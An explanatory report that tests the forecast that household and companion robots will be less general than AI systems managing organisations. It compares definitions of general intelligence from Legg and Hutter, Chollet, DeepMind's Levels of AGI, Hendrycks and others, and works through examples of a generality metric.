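# Narrow and general AI: why servant and companion robots may be less general than systems that manage firms and governments

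## The forecast and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of work they can do. A chess program can only play chess, whereas a person can also cook a meal, comfort a friend and keep a shop's accounts. Researchers call the chess program narrow and would call a machine with the person's range general. Most systems fall somewhere in between, so one system can be more general than another.

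One forecast ties the difference between narrow and general AI to the jobs that AI systems will do. Robots that clean houses, look after people or keep them company would be able to do little beyond their own work, while the systems that run companies and governments would need to be good at nearly everything.

### Hall's ladder

The clearest version comes from J. Storrs Hall, who writes on AI and nanotechnology. In a post for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with future technologies, he listed four stages that AI must pass through before it could take over the world, and gave them mock species names:

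1. *Robo insectis* has only rote skills that someone coded by hand. Hall's examples include the Roomba vacuum cleaner, industrial robots and dictation programs.
2. *Robo habilis* is at the level of Rosie, the robot housemaid of the cartoon series *The Jetsons*. It can handle service jobs in the real world but could not be a rocket scientist.
3. *Robo sapiens* covers any human capability, up to and including those of rocket scientists, AI researchers and corporate executives.
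4. *Robo googolis* is a set of top *Robo sapiens* minds, wired together and running at high speed, about as able as Google.

Hall adds a joking fifth stage, *Robo unclesammus*, because a single *Robo googolis* could not take over the world any more than Google could. This puts the housemaid two stages below the large company and three below the government.

The ladder supports the forecast less than it seems to, mainly because its rungs are periods in time. Hall puts the housemaid before the executive because he expects AI to reach a housemaid's level first, and he guesses that progress from *habilis* to *sapiens* will take at least a decade, maybe two. He does not claim that robot housemaids will stay at that level once robot executives exist, so a household in the later period might well have a *Robo sapiens* doing the housework.

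The rungs also mix up how hard a machine's tasks are with how many kinds of task it can do. The step from *habilis* to *sapiens* involves both, but the step from *sapiens* to *googolis* looks like mostly an increase in speed and numbers. Hall had already described a machine that could stand in for a sizeable company in *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. He compared it to the ten smartest people you know, stripped of their egos and copied until there are a thousand, all willing to work on the same project, or equivalently to one very bright person with a thousand times as long for any given task. Such a machine would get far more done than one executive, but it would not obviously be more general.

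Hall's scale of AI ability has no separate level for companion robots. He uses the word "parahuman" for AI built around theories of how people work, and he names the sociable robots of the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal as likely forerunners. He says the word can apply to AI at any level of ability. The parahuman AI he looks forward to would have broader abilities than a limited companion, acting as lawyer, doctor, accountant and secretary.

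### The argument in two premises

Hall does not argue for the forecast step by step, so this is a reconstruction of reasoning that would support it. The first premise is that serving people or keeping them company demands less generality than managing an organisation. The second is that developers will make each AI system no more general than its job demands. The conclusion is that servants and companions will be less general than systems that manage organisations.

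The conclusion needs a third premise, that the managing system is general enough for its job. If *D* is the generality that a job demands and *G* is the generality of the system that does it, the second premise gives *G*(servant) ≤ *D*(servant), and the first gives *D*(servant) < *D*(manager). Concluding that *G*(servant) < *G*(manager) also requires *D*(manager) ≤ *G*(manager). This last condition can fail, because organisations can hand decisions to software that is not fit to make them. Hall himself worries about "human idiots putting their AI idiots in charge" of things that neither understands. A collection of narrow services might also do the managing between them, instead of a single system, as Eric Drexler has proposed for AI more broadly.

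Hall's ladder is relevant only to the first premise. It expresses his view that a housemaid's work requires less ability than an executive's. It doesn't explain why a manufacturer would stop at the housemaid's level if a more capable robot were available at the same price. The second premise is about costs and choices, so it needs separate evidence.

The inequalities treat generality as a single quantity, which some philosophers reject. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any way of weighting all possible goals and environments to produce one score is arbitrary, and that a system will score high on one plausible weighting and low on another. They point out that grasping with five fingers and responding to emotional cues both take intelligence, although neither obviously belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. Housework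 relies heavily on grasping, and companionship on responding to emotional cues, so ranking jobs by how much abstract reasoning they involve makes the work of servants and companions seem simpler than it is. Hall concedes part of this when he calls human equivalence a misleading idea, because AI had already passed the human range in chess but had yet to reach it in reading and writing.

People also disagree about which job a fully general machine would have to do. In a 1997 article quoted in a Stack Exchange post, the physicist Mark Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence partly as usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* instead describes a household task, the "coffee test", which many people attribute to the Apple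 co-founder Steve Wozniak. To pass, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make coffee. If that is a fair test of general intelligence, then a servant's chore requires a fully general machine, which casts doubt on the first premise. The same article cites a 1970 prediction by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, which listed greasing a car, playing office politics and telling a joke together as things machines would be able to do.

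A separate argument leads to the forecast's conclusion about robots without either premise. A robot can only do what its body allows. In his post for the Foresight Institute, Hall observes that robot brains benefit from Moore's law, the exponential growth in the power of computer chips, but robot bodies do not. He expects a strange period in which "beige boxes" replace office workers while manual workers remain cheaper than a fully capable humanoid body. During that period, a housemaid robot's hands, motors and price would limit it to a small range of tasks, however general its software. This argument conflicts with the ladder as a guide to what people will see first, because it has machines taking over office work before housework. It also doesn't apply to a companion that exists only as a chatbot.

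### The basic vocabulary

In this report, a task is a piece of work whose result someone can check, such as emptying a dishwasher or approving an invoice. Any count of tasks is somewhat arbitrary, because "clean the kitchen" could be one task or forty. A narrow system, or specialist, is competent at one task or a few related ones. A general system, or generalist, is competent at a wide range of tasks or can learn them.

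A system's generality is the range of kinds of task it can do, and its capability is how difficult those tasks are. A system can be very capable in its own domain without being at all general, as self-driving cars and chess programs are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a self-driving car could not make a valid chess move even with the board in clear view of its camera, and that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

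The forecast compares three kinds of system. A servant robot has a body and does physical chores or cares for a person. A companion system is a robot or chatbot whose main purpose is conversation and company. A managing system plans, allocates resources and makes decisions for an organisation, such as a shop, a firm or a public body. Some machines will fit more than one category, such as a care robot that chats while it fetches pills.

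A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then puts to many uses. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to make the model better at a particular job. Deployed scope is the range of tasks that a product's maker allows and equips the product to do. This range can be much narrower than what the underlying model could do. For example, a hotel's booking assistant might answer only questions about rooms, although the model behind it could translate a contract.

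"Narrow AI" is easy to confuse with "weak AI", a term from the philosophy of mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally is a mind. He argued against the strong view with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His written answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

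None of this concerns breadth. Searle's main target was a program with a very narrow skill, answering questions about short stories, yet its admirers made the strong claim that it understood the stories. If Searle is right, a machine could run a government competently and still understand nothing. People confuse strong AI with breadth partly because the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" as the opposite of "narrow AI". According to CogSci Summaries, a site of notes on research papers, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel preferred "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) partly to avoid Searle's meaning.

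### From a general problem solver to foundation models

The ambition to build a general system is much older than the terms now used for it. *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) described a program called the General Problem Solver. The program compared its current state with its goal, found a difference, looked for an operation that would reduce that difference, and made applying that operation a subgoal. The paper illustrated the method with a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start because it needs a battery, so the parent telephones a repair shop that has batteries.

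Newell and colleagues called the program "general" because they had kept its problem-solving method separate from the subject matter, so the same method could prove theorems in logic and identities in trigonometry. For each new subject, though, a person had to supply the program with the relevant objects, operations and kinds of difference.

In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, a 1986 postscript to his 1971 Turing Award lecture, John McCarthy judged that the program had failed as a general problem solver. Most problems do not consist of turning one expression into another, he wrote, and most useful knowledge does not fit into rules for doing so. He thought the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever". A small addition to what a program did often meant rewriting it from the beginning. McCarthy wanted a single store of common sense that any program could draw on, but nobody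 knew how to make one. His examples of what it should hold cover the forecast's housemaid, companion and manager: what a robot needs to know about moving objects, what a person knows about his family, and the facts about buying and selling.

The successes of the following decades came from specialized programs. Mycin, a medical program that McCarthy discusses, had many rules for identifying the bacterium making a patient ill, but could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow in the body. Nigel Shadbolt's *From So Simple a Beginning* (2022) discusses IBM's Deep Blue, which could evaluate at least a hundred million chess positions a second when it beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its builders' insight was hard to apply to any other task. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and its range of topics made it seem general, but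 the attempt to turn it into a physician produced only assistants for routine tasks.

The word "narrow" caught on in this setting. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel applied "narrow AI" to the vast bulk of the field, meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess or medical diagnosis. Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up the term from Kurzweil. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls getting the opposite term, "AGI", from Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, and learning only later that Gubrud had used it first.

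Foundation models let developers train a model once, at great expense, and then adapt it to a wide range of tasks. Shadbolt's example is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). He still concluded that AI systems remained single-task designs and that a general one was unlikely any time soon, which fits poorly with his own account of GPT-3. He published this in spring 2022, before chatbots built on such models reached a mass audience.

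The forecast's second premise was almost obviously true in the days of Mycin and Deep Blue. Every extra kind of task took extra labour, so nobody would have given a cleaning robot the ability to read a balance sheet. Foundation models make the premise less certain, because they start out broad and the developer narrows them afterwards, if at all. A developer can fine-tune one copy of a model on recordings of robot movements, so that it produces motor commands, and connect another copy to a company's accounts and ordering software. The servant robot and the managing system then run on the same model.

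A robot housemaid and a ministry's system may start from copies of the same model and still end up differing in generality. Fine-tuning may weaken abilities that the robot's copy started with, the body will limit what it can physically do, and its maker may block everything outside housework. But suppose the robot's model could still draft a ministry's budget, and its maker has never connected it to a ministry. The robot is then less general than the ministry's system in deployed scope, but its underlying model is about as general. A forecaster has to say whether the forecast is about deployed scope or the underlying model.

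## What it means for a system to be general

The forecast compares how general different systems are, so testing it requires a definition of "general". Researchers have proposed many, and the choice can determine whether a household robot counts as more or less general than an agent that runs a shop.

Definitions of general AI differ mainly on whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and on which tasks count. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing definitions along these lines and lists four possible answers to which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do.

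Both questions matter for a servant robot. Suppose one robot can do thirty chores when delivered but never learns another, while a second can do only five but quickly learns more. The first is more general if we count only what a robot can already do, but the second is more general if we count learning. Under a definition that counts only mental tasks, being able to fold a shirt would not make either robot more general.

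Three imaginary systems make the definitions easier to compare:

- The protein-folding model predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, more accurately than any person could. It does nothing else, and it stopped learning when its training ended.
- The household robot does about thirty chores in homes it has never seen, follows short spoken orders, and can learn a new chore from a few demonstrations. It can't write a letter or do a sum.
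- The shop agent is a large language model that someone has connected to a shop's email, accounts and ordering software. It sets prices, orders stock and answers customers. The same model could also write an essay or solve an equation. It has no body, and since its training is over it keeps anything new in written notes.

### Every computable task

Legg and Hutter (2007) give the widest definition in *Universal Intelligence*, counting every task that a computer could in principle simulate. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, summarized them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned that phrase into a formula.

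In their set-up, an environment sends an agent an observation and a numerical reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent isn't told its goal, so it has to work it out from the rewards. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player will notice after some rounds and change the guess.

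The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent.
- μ is a single environment, such as the coin game or chess.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
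- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 20 bits longer counts for about a millionth as much.

Some such weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can weight infinitely many environments equally. Legg and Hutter chose theirs to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

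They apply the formula to Deep Blue, the chess computer. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but its total score is very low because chess is complex and so has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward in any other environment. A simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. The protein-folding model would score as low as Deep Blue for the same reason.

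Legg and Hutter's definition seems to cover both doing tasks and learning them. The score consists entirely of reward, but the agent enters each environment without knowing how it works, so in most of them it has to learn in order to collect much. Legg and Hutter also point out that the measure tests how quickly an agent learns from past data. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore seem only half right to treat the definition as being about doing tasks and not about learning them.

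Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. K also depends on which basic computer the programs are written for, and switching computers can change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter expect this effect to be small for highly intelligent machines, but the weighting remains somewhat arbitrary, which was Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about any single score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

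The weighting is the main difficulty for the forecast. A kitchen and a shop are both extremely complex, so success in either environment adds almost nothing to the total score. Most of the score comes from very simple environments, such as one that rewards the agent for alternating between two actions. The shop agent would probably beat the household robot in such an environment, because a language model can read a list of past rewards and find the pattern, whereas the robot learns by copying demonstrations. That advantage has little to do with which of them could do more kinds of human work.

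### Learning efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks, and argues that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure. His measure accounts for the knowledge built into the system at the start (its priors), the amount of experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from those it had met before. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea roughly as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning needed.

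Chollet leaves skill out because developers can supply it themselves, either by writing the solution into the program or by providing unlimited training data. He gives the example of a look-up table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored and repeats the action recorded there. Given enough examples, such a table could master any video game, but it would be no better at anything else. He makes a similar point about OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game *Dota 2* after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its makers opening it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

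The difficulty of a job for people may not show how general a system must be to do it. Allen Newell, one of the designers of the General Problem Solver, wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Chollet replies that this is true of people, but that a computer can win by shortcuts that need none of these abilities. Similarly, a human executive uses a wide range of abilities, but a system that does the same job may not need them.

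Shortcuts only work if developers can state in advance exactly what they want. Chollet says that when the surroundings are too unpredictable for that, developers have to aim for flexibility directly, and he gives most real-world robotics as an example. If he is right, household robots are among the machines that most need to be general, which is nearly the opposite of the forecast's first premise.

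Chollet's definition leaves out the range of things a system can already do, which is part of what people normally mean by a generalist. Legg and Hutter mention the young child, who learns quickly but can't yet do many things that an adult can. A household that needed someone to cook dinner tonight would prefer the adult. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

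### Levels and degrees of breadth

Other definitions are based on what a system can do now, compared with what people can do. The best known is "Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which classifies systems by performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes its definitions of both. Performance is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold".

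On the performance scale, Level 0 is no AI and Level 1 is "Emerging". A "Competent" system (Level 2) matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system (Level 3) the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system (Level 4) the 99th. A "Superhuman" system (Level 5) outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example of Virtuoso Narrow AI, and report that the AI systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI" under this scheme.

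Because the framework defines generality by a threshold, a system's generality depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose the household robot does all thirty chores but is slower and clumsier than most professional cleaners. It is competent at none of them if the threshold is the 50th percentile, but may be competent at all thirty if the threshold is lowered to the 10th.

According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which adapts the framework's table, "general" there means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. This is a more serious problem for the forecast, because a robot that beat every human at every chore would still count as narrow. Including learning also makes the framework a hybrid, since a system can't count as general unless it can learn, but learning is only one of the tasks.

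*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, credits the framework with making breadth an explicit scale and grading autonomy separately. Grading autonomy separately is useful for systems that manage businesses, because a program that only advises a shopkeeper may have the same range of abilities as one that places the orders itself. The paper finds the percentiles underspecified, and notes that the choice of tests and any later revision remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework.

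Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the generality of AI agents in five degrees. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), they go by the number and diversity of tasks an agent can do, whereas Morris and colleagues separate narrow from general systems by a performance threshold. The five degrees are closer to the kind of generality that matters for the forecast, because a system can be mediocre at many tasks and still be broad. But an agent's degree depends on how one counts tasks, since thirty chores could be thirty kinds of work or one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also observe that, to transform society, a technology must not only be broad but also keep improving, spread throughout the economy and lead to further inventions.

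### The well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose a more exact human standard. They count a system as AGI if it at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, so a system that matches the educated adult on all ten scores 100%.

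| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, reading other minds | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2% | 4% |
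| Long-term memory storage | Continually learning new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

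Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. That ability includes remembering a person's preferences and applying them later without a reminder, and recalling particular events, including where and when they happened. A companion that forgets last week's conversation lacks it, and so does a servant that has to be told again where the plates go. The shop agent's written notes work around the same gap.

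Newer models have overtaken the ones that were scored. No scores for later models seem to have been published, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relies on those from 2025. So 57% is a poor guide to how general the best systems are now, though the breakdown still shows what the definition counts.

The psychologist McGrew combined earlier theories into a list of sixteen broad abilities, including touch, the sense of bodily movement and motor skill. Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory abilities from that list because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors. But mental and physical abilities are hard to separate in kitchen work. To pick up an egg, a robot needs a decent hand, but it also needs to judge how hard to squeeze, and that judgement depends on software as much as answering a riddle does.

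Chollet had already argued in 2019 against two features of this approach. He thought researchers should treat maps of human ability as inspiration at best, because psychologists still dispute them and they may be too centred on humans. He would also have left out reading and writing, which he regarded as skills that people acquire through experience. Legg and Hutter worried that a machine could earn a respectable IQ score with a set of separate programs, one for each type of question, and be almost useless outside the test. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against this by specifying kinds of task rather than fixed questions, so testers can use whatever good examples exist at the time.

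Other researchers think the human standard should be wider or higher. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing measures miss part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, and it proposes its own list of abilities. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, set a higher standard at Davos in January 2026. According to Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026), he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. No single person could meet that definition, which compares machines with humanity's best but still covers only cognitive abilities.

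### Paid work and useful work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without separating mental work from physical work. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson similarly wrote in 2005 that machines with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people get paid for. People get paid to clean houses and care for the elderly, so under these definitions a household robot's work counts as much as a manager's. Friendship is mostly unpaid, so whether a companion robot's work counts depends on how one defines economic value.

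Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, reject all of the definitions above. They argue that a definition should be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and that each of these falls short. They say universal intelligence is not feasible because no system with finite resources could do well at everything computable. They consider definitions that take humans as the standard inconsistent because these call a limited range of tasks "general". They fault OpenAI's definition because testing it would mean comparing machines with people on an ever-growing list of tasks.

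Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. SAI is measured by how quickly the system learns new tasks. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they refuse to call such a system general and see no reason to measure progress against human intelligence.

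Refusing to use the word "general" makes less practical difference than it appears to, because almost everyone else in this debate would call a single system general if it could learn any human job and then do it better than people. SAI adds a distinction between the system that learns and the specialist it becomes. Goldfeder and colleagues say that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. On that view, a very adaptable learning system could produce a household robot that does only housework, and the robot's narrowness would not mean that the technology was limited.

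SAI has a problem similar to the one its proposers find in OpenAI's definition. To measure how fast a system learns, someone must choose the tasks, and only useful tasks outside the human range are supposed to count. Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not defined usefulness precisely and leave that debate to others. A tester who chose only office tasks would get a different ranking from one who included plumbing.

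### Whether people are general

The objection to calling humans general had caused a public argument a few weeks before the SAI paper. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports what LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 and how Hassabis answered on the social network X. LeCun's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence.
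2. Human intelligence is highly specialised.
3. So the idea of general intelligence makes no sense.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. LeCun's main evidence for it is chess, which he says people are bad at because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. He also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers long ago mastered things people find intellectually hard, such as calculus, while robots still can't do what any cat can. He says people are under an illusion when they think of themselves as general.

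In the 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from the number of possible functions, meaning rules that give an answer for every possible input. They say that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of these rules. An example that is not in the paper shows why. If an input consists of 300 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^300 possible inputs. A rule can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2^(2^300) possible rules. A memory able to store whichever of these rules it was given would need 2^300 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a brain can store almost none of the rules.

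Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and that brains are in fact extremely general. His case also has steps:

1. A system is general if its design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.
2. The human brain is approximately a Turing machine, the idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and so are foundation models.
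3. So brains and foundation models are general.

He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the tasks it is learning. He also used the chess example to support his own view. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, may not play perfectly, since his memory and time are limited, but it is amazing that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

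The 2026 paper disputes that the idealised case matters. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which the paper calls far from obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". According to the paper, people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

The counting argument is correct, but it would rule out generality in any machine of realistic size. Nearly all of those rules have no pattern and could only be written out as an enormous table, so no such machine could store them either, and hardly anyone would want it to. A commenter made this point years earlier under a forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, which argued that humans are far from general because they would be hopeless at predicting what a random, complicated Turing machine would do. The commenter replied that nothing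 with limited computing power could predict it. The commenter added that people had learned to specialise in chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any creature specialised for them, which is hard to explain if human intelligence is narrow in the ordinary sense.

Hassabis's criterion comes close to counting every computer as general. With unlimited time and memory, an ordinary office computer could learn a great deal by trying every possible program in turn, and Legg and Hutter note that success through this kind of exhaustive search needn't take much intelligence. Since LeCun's standard makes nothing general, neither standard helps compare a robot housemaid with a robot executive. The useful comparison is how much of the range of human work each robot could do or learn in a realistic time. Hassabis and LeCun disagree about this much less than their language suggests,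 since Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise and LeCun's paper says people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

Moravec's paradox is the part of LeCun's case that matters most for the forecast. According to Kahn, LeCun said at Davos in January 2026 that AI systems could pass the bar exam and write code but couldn't deal with the real world, which was why there were no domestic robots. Hall's ladder places the housemaid below the executive, and most people would rank the difficulty of the two jobs the same way. But that ranking may reflect which abilities come easily to humans, and the housemaid's job could be harder for a machine.

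### Three systems under seven definitions

The table applies each definition to the three imaginary systems. The verdicts are rough, and those on the shop agent are based on everything its language model can do.

| Definition | Protein-folding model | Household robot | Shop agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Very low | Probably low | Probably the highest of the three |
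| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Low, however accurate it is | Possibly the highest, if a few demonstrations are enough | Depends on how well it handles unfamiliar tasks; existing knowledge earns nothing |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Superhuman but narrow | Narrow, however good at chores | General, at a level that depends on its skill |
| Five degrees of generality (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | At or near the bottom | Higher, by an amount that depends on how one counts chores | Probably higher still |
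| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | About 0% | Low, with some credit for sight, hearing and speed | Up to 57% if it runs on GPT-5 |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not AGI | Not AGI, but its chores count | Not AGI |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Not SAI, and it no longer adapts | Not SAI, but it adapts to new chores | Not SAI; adapts only through its notes |

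Under every definition, the protein-folding model is narrow or falls short of the standard. The definitions differ in how they compare the robot and the agent. Neither system meets OpenAI's definition or the standard for SAI, so those two definitions alone can't show which is more general, although the speed of learning associated with SAI could. Chollet's measure could rank the robot as more general than the agent.

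The two definitions that count only mental tasks rate the agent as more general than the robot, almost regardless of what the robot can do. Teaching the robot three hundred more chores would not move it out of the narrow column of Levels of AGI, and would barely change its score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. A forecaster who relies on either definition partly assumes that the robot is less general, because housework hardly counts towards generality. A fair comparison has to count physical tasks as well as mental ones.

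The shop agent's lead over the robot also depends on counting abilities that the shop never uses. Its owner may have blocked it from writing essays or discussing anything except stock and prices. If it were judged only on the tasks it is allowed to do, Levels of AGI would class it as narrow, like the robot, and the robot's thirty chores might well place it higher on the five degrees than an agent with a handful of office tasks.

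## Measuring generality apart from capability

Several of the definitions above combine breadth and skill in one score, so a system that does a few things very well can score the same as one that does many things fairly well. Such a score is hard to use here because the forecast is about breadth alone. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) scores breadth and skill separately. It calls a system fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. A home assistant that could do every simple thing anyone asked, and nothing hard, would be fully general but not very capable.

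### From a curve to a generality score

The method needs a set of tasks, each with a difficulty, *h*. Testers can base *h* on a feature of the task, such as how many scents a rat has to remember, or on how many other people or machines failed it. They then score the system on each task from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success) and plot its average score at each difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this graph the agent characteristic curve, ψ(h). It usually slopes downwards, because most systems do worse as tasks get harder.

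Four quantities follow from the curve, with all integrals running from zero difficulty upwards:

- Capability is the area under the curve: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh. It has the same units as difficulty.
- Expected difficulty is the average difficulty of the tasks that the system succeeds at: ℍ = M / Ψ, where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh.
- Spread is S = √((2ℍ − Ψ) × Ψ), which is the same as √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality is the inverse of spread: Γ = 1 / S.

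Suppose a system does every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Its capability (Ψ) is 5, and the average difficulty of its successes (ℍ) is 2.5, half its capability. So 2ℍ − Ψ is zero, which makes the spread zero and the generality infinite. If the system instead fails some easy tasks but does enough harder ones to keep its capability at 5, the average difficulty of its successes rises above 2.5 and the spread grows.

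A fully general system is also easy to predict, because if it can do one task, it can do every easier one. A family who had watched such a robot carry a full tray upstairs would know it could carry an empty one.

The paper uses an example to show why average scores aren't enough to measure generality. Two agents attempt six tasks, each made up of four pass-or-fail items, and both average 0.625, or 15 items out of 24. The first agent passes at least one item in every task, and its scores vary little between tasks (a variance of 0.016). The second fails two tasks completely (a variance of 0.203). The second agent is still more general under the metric, because the metric accounts for the difficulty of the items. The second agent is consistently good at easy items and gets sharply worse on harder ones, while the first is about equally unreliable at every difficulty. The first also fails every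 item in one of the four subject areas.

### A servant and a planner

We can use the same formulas to compare a servant robot with a planner, a system that does desk work. Suppose that at every difficulty, half the tasks are physical and half are desk work. The servant can do every task of both kinds up to difficulty 3, and nothing harder. The planner can do every desk task up to difficulty 9 but no physical tasks, so its curve is flat at 0.5 from difficulty 0 to 9.

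For the servant:

- Ψ = 3
- M = 3² / 2 = 4.5, so ℍ = 4.5 / 3 = 1.5
- S = √(2 × 4.5 − 3²) = √0 = 0

For the planner:

- Ψ = 0.5 × 9 = 4.5
- M = 0.5 × 9² / 2 = 20.25, so ℍ = 20.25 / 4.5 = 4.5
- S = √(2 × 20.25 − 4.5²) = √20.25 = 4.5

The servant is therefore more general but less capable than the planner. If the testers leave out physical tasks, the planner's curve rises to 1 at every difficulty up to 9. Its capability doubles and its spread disappears, making it as general as the servant and three times as capable.

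| System | Tasks counted | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | All | 3 | 0 | Infinite |
| Planner | All | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Servant | Desk work only | 3 | 0 | Infinite |
| Planner | Desk work only | 9 | 0 | Infinite |

Improving the planner can make it either more or less general. If it learns to do physical tasks up to difficulty 2, its capability rises to 5.5 and its spread falls to 3.5. If it improves only at desk work, up to difficulty 13, its capability and spread both rise to 6.5. The second case is similar to making a language model better at mathematics while it still can't pick up a cup.

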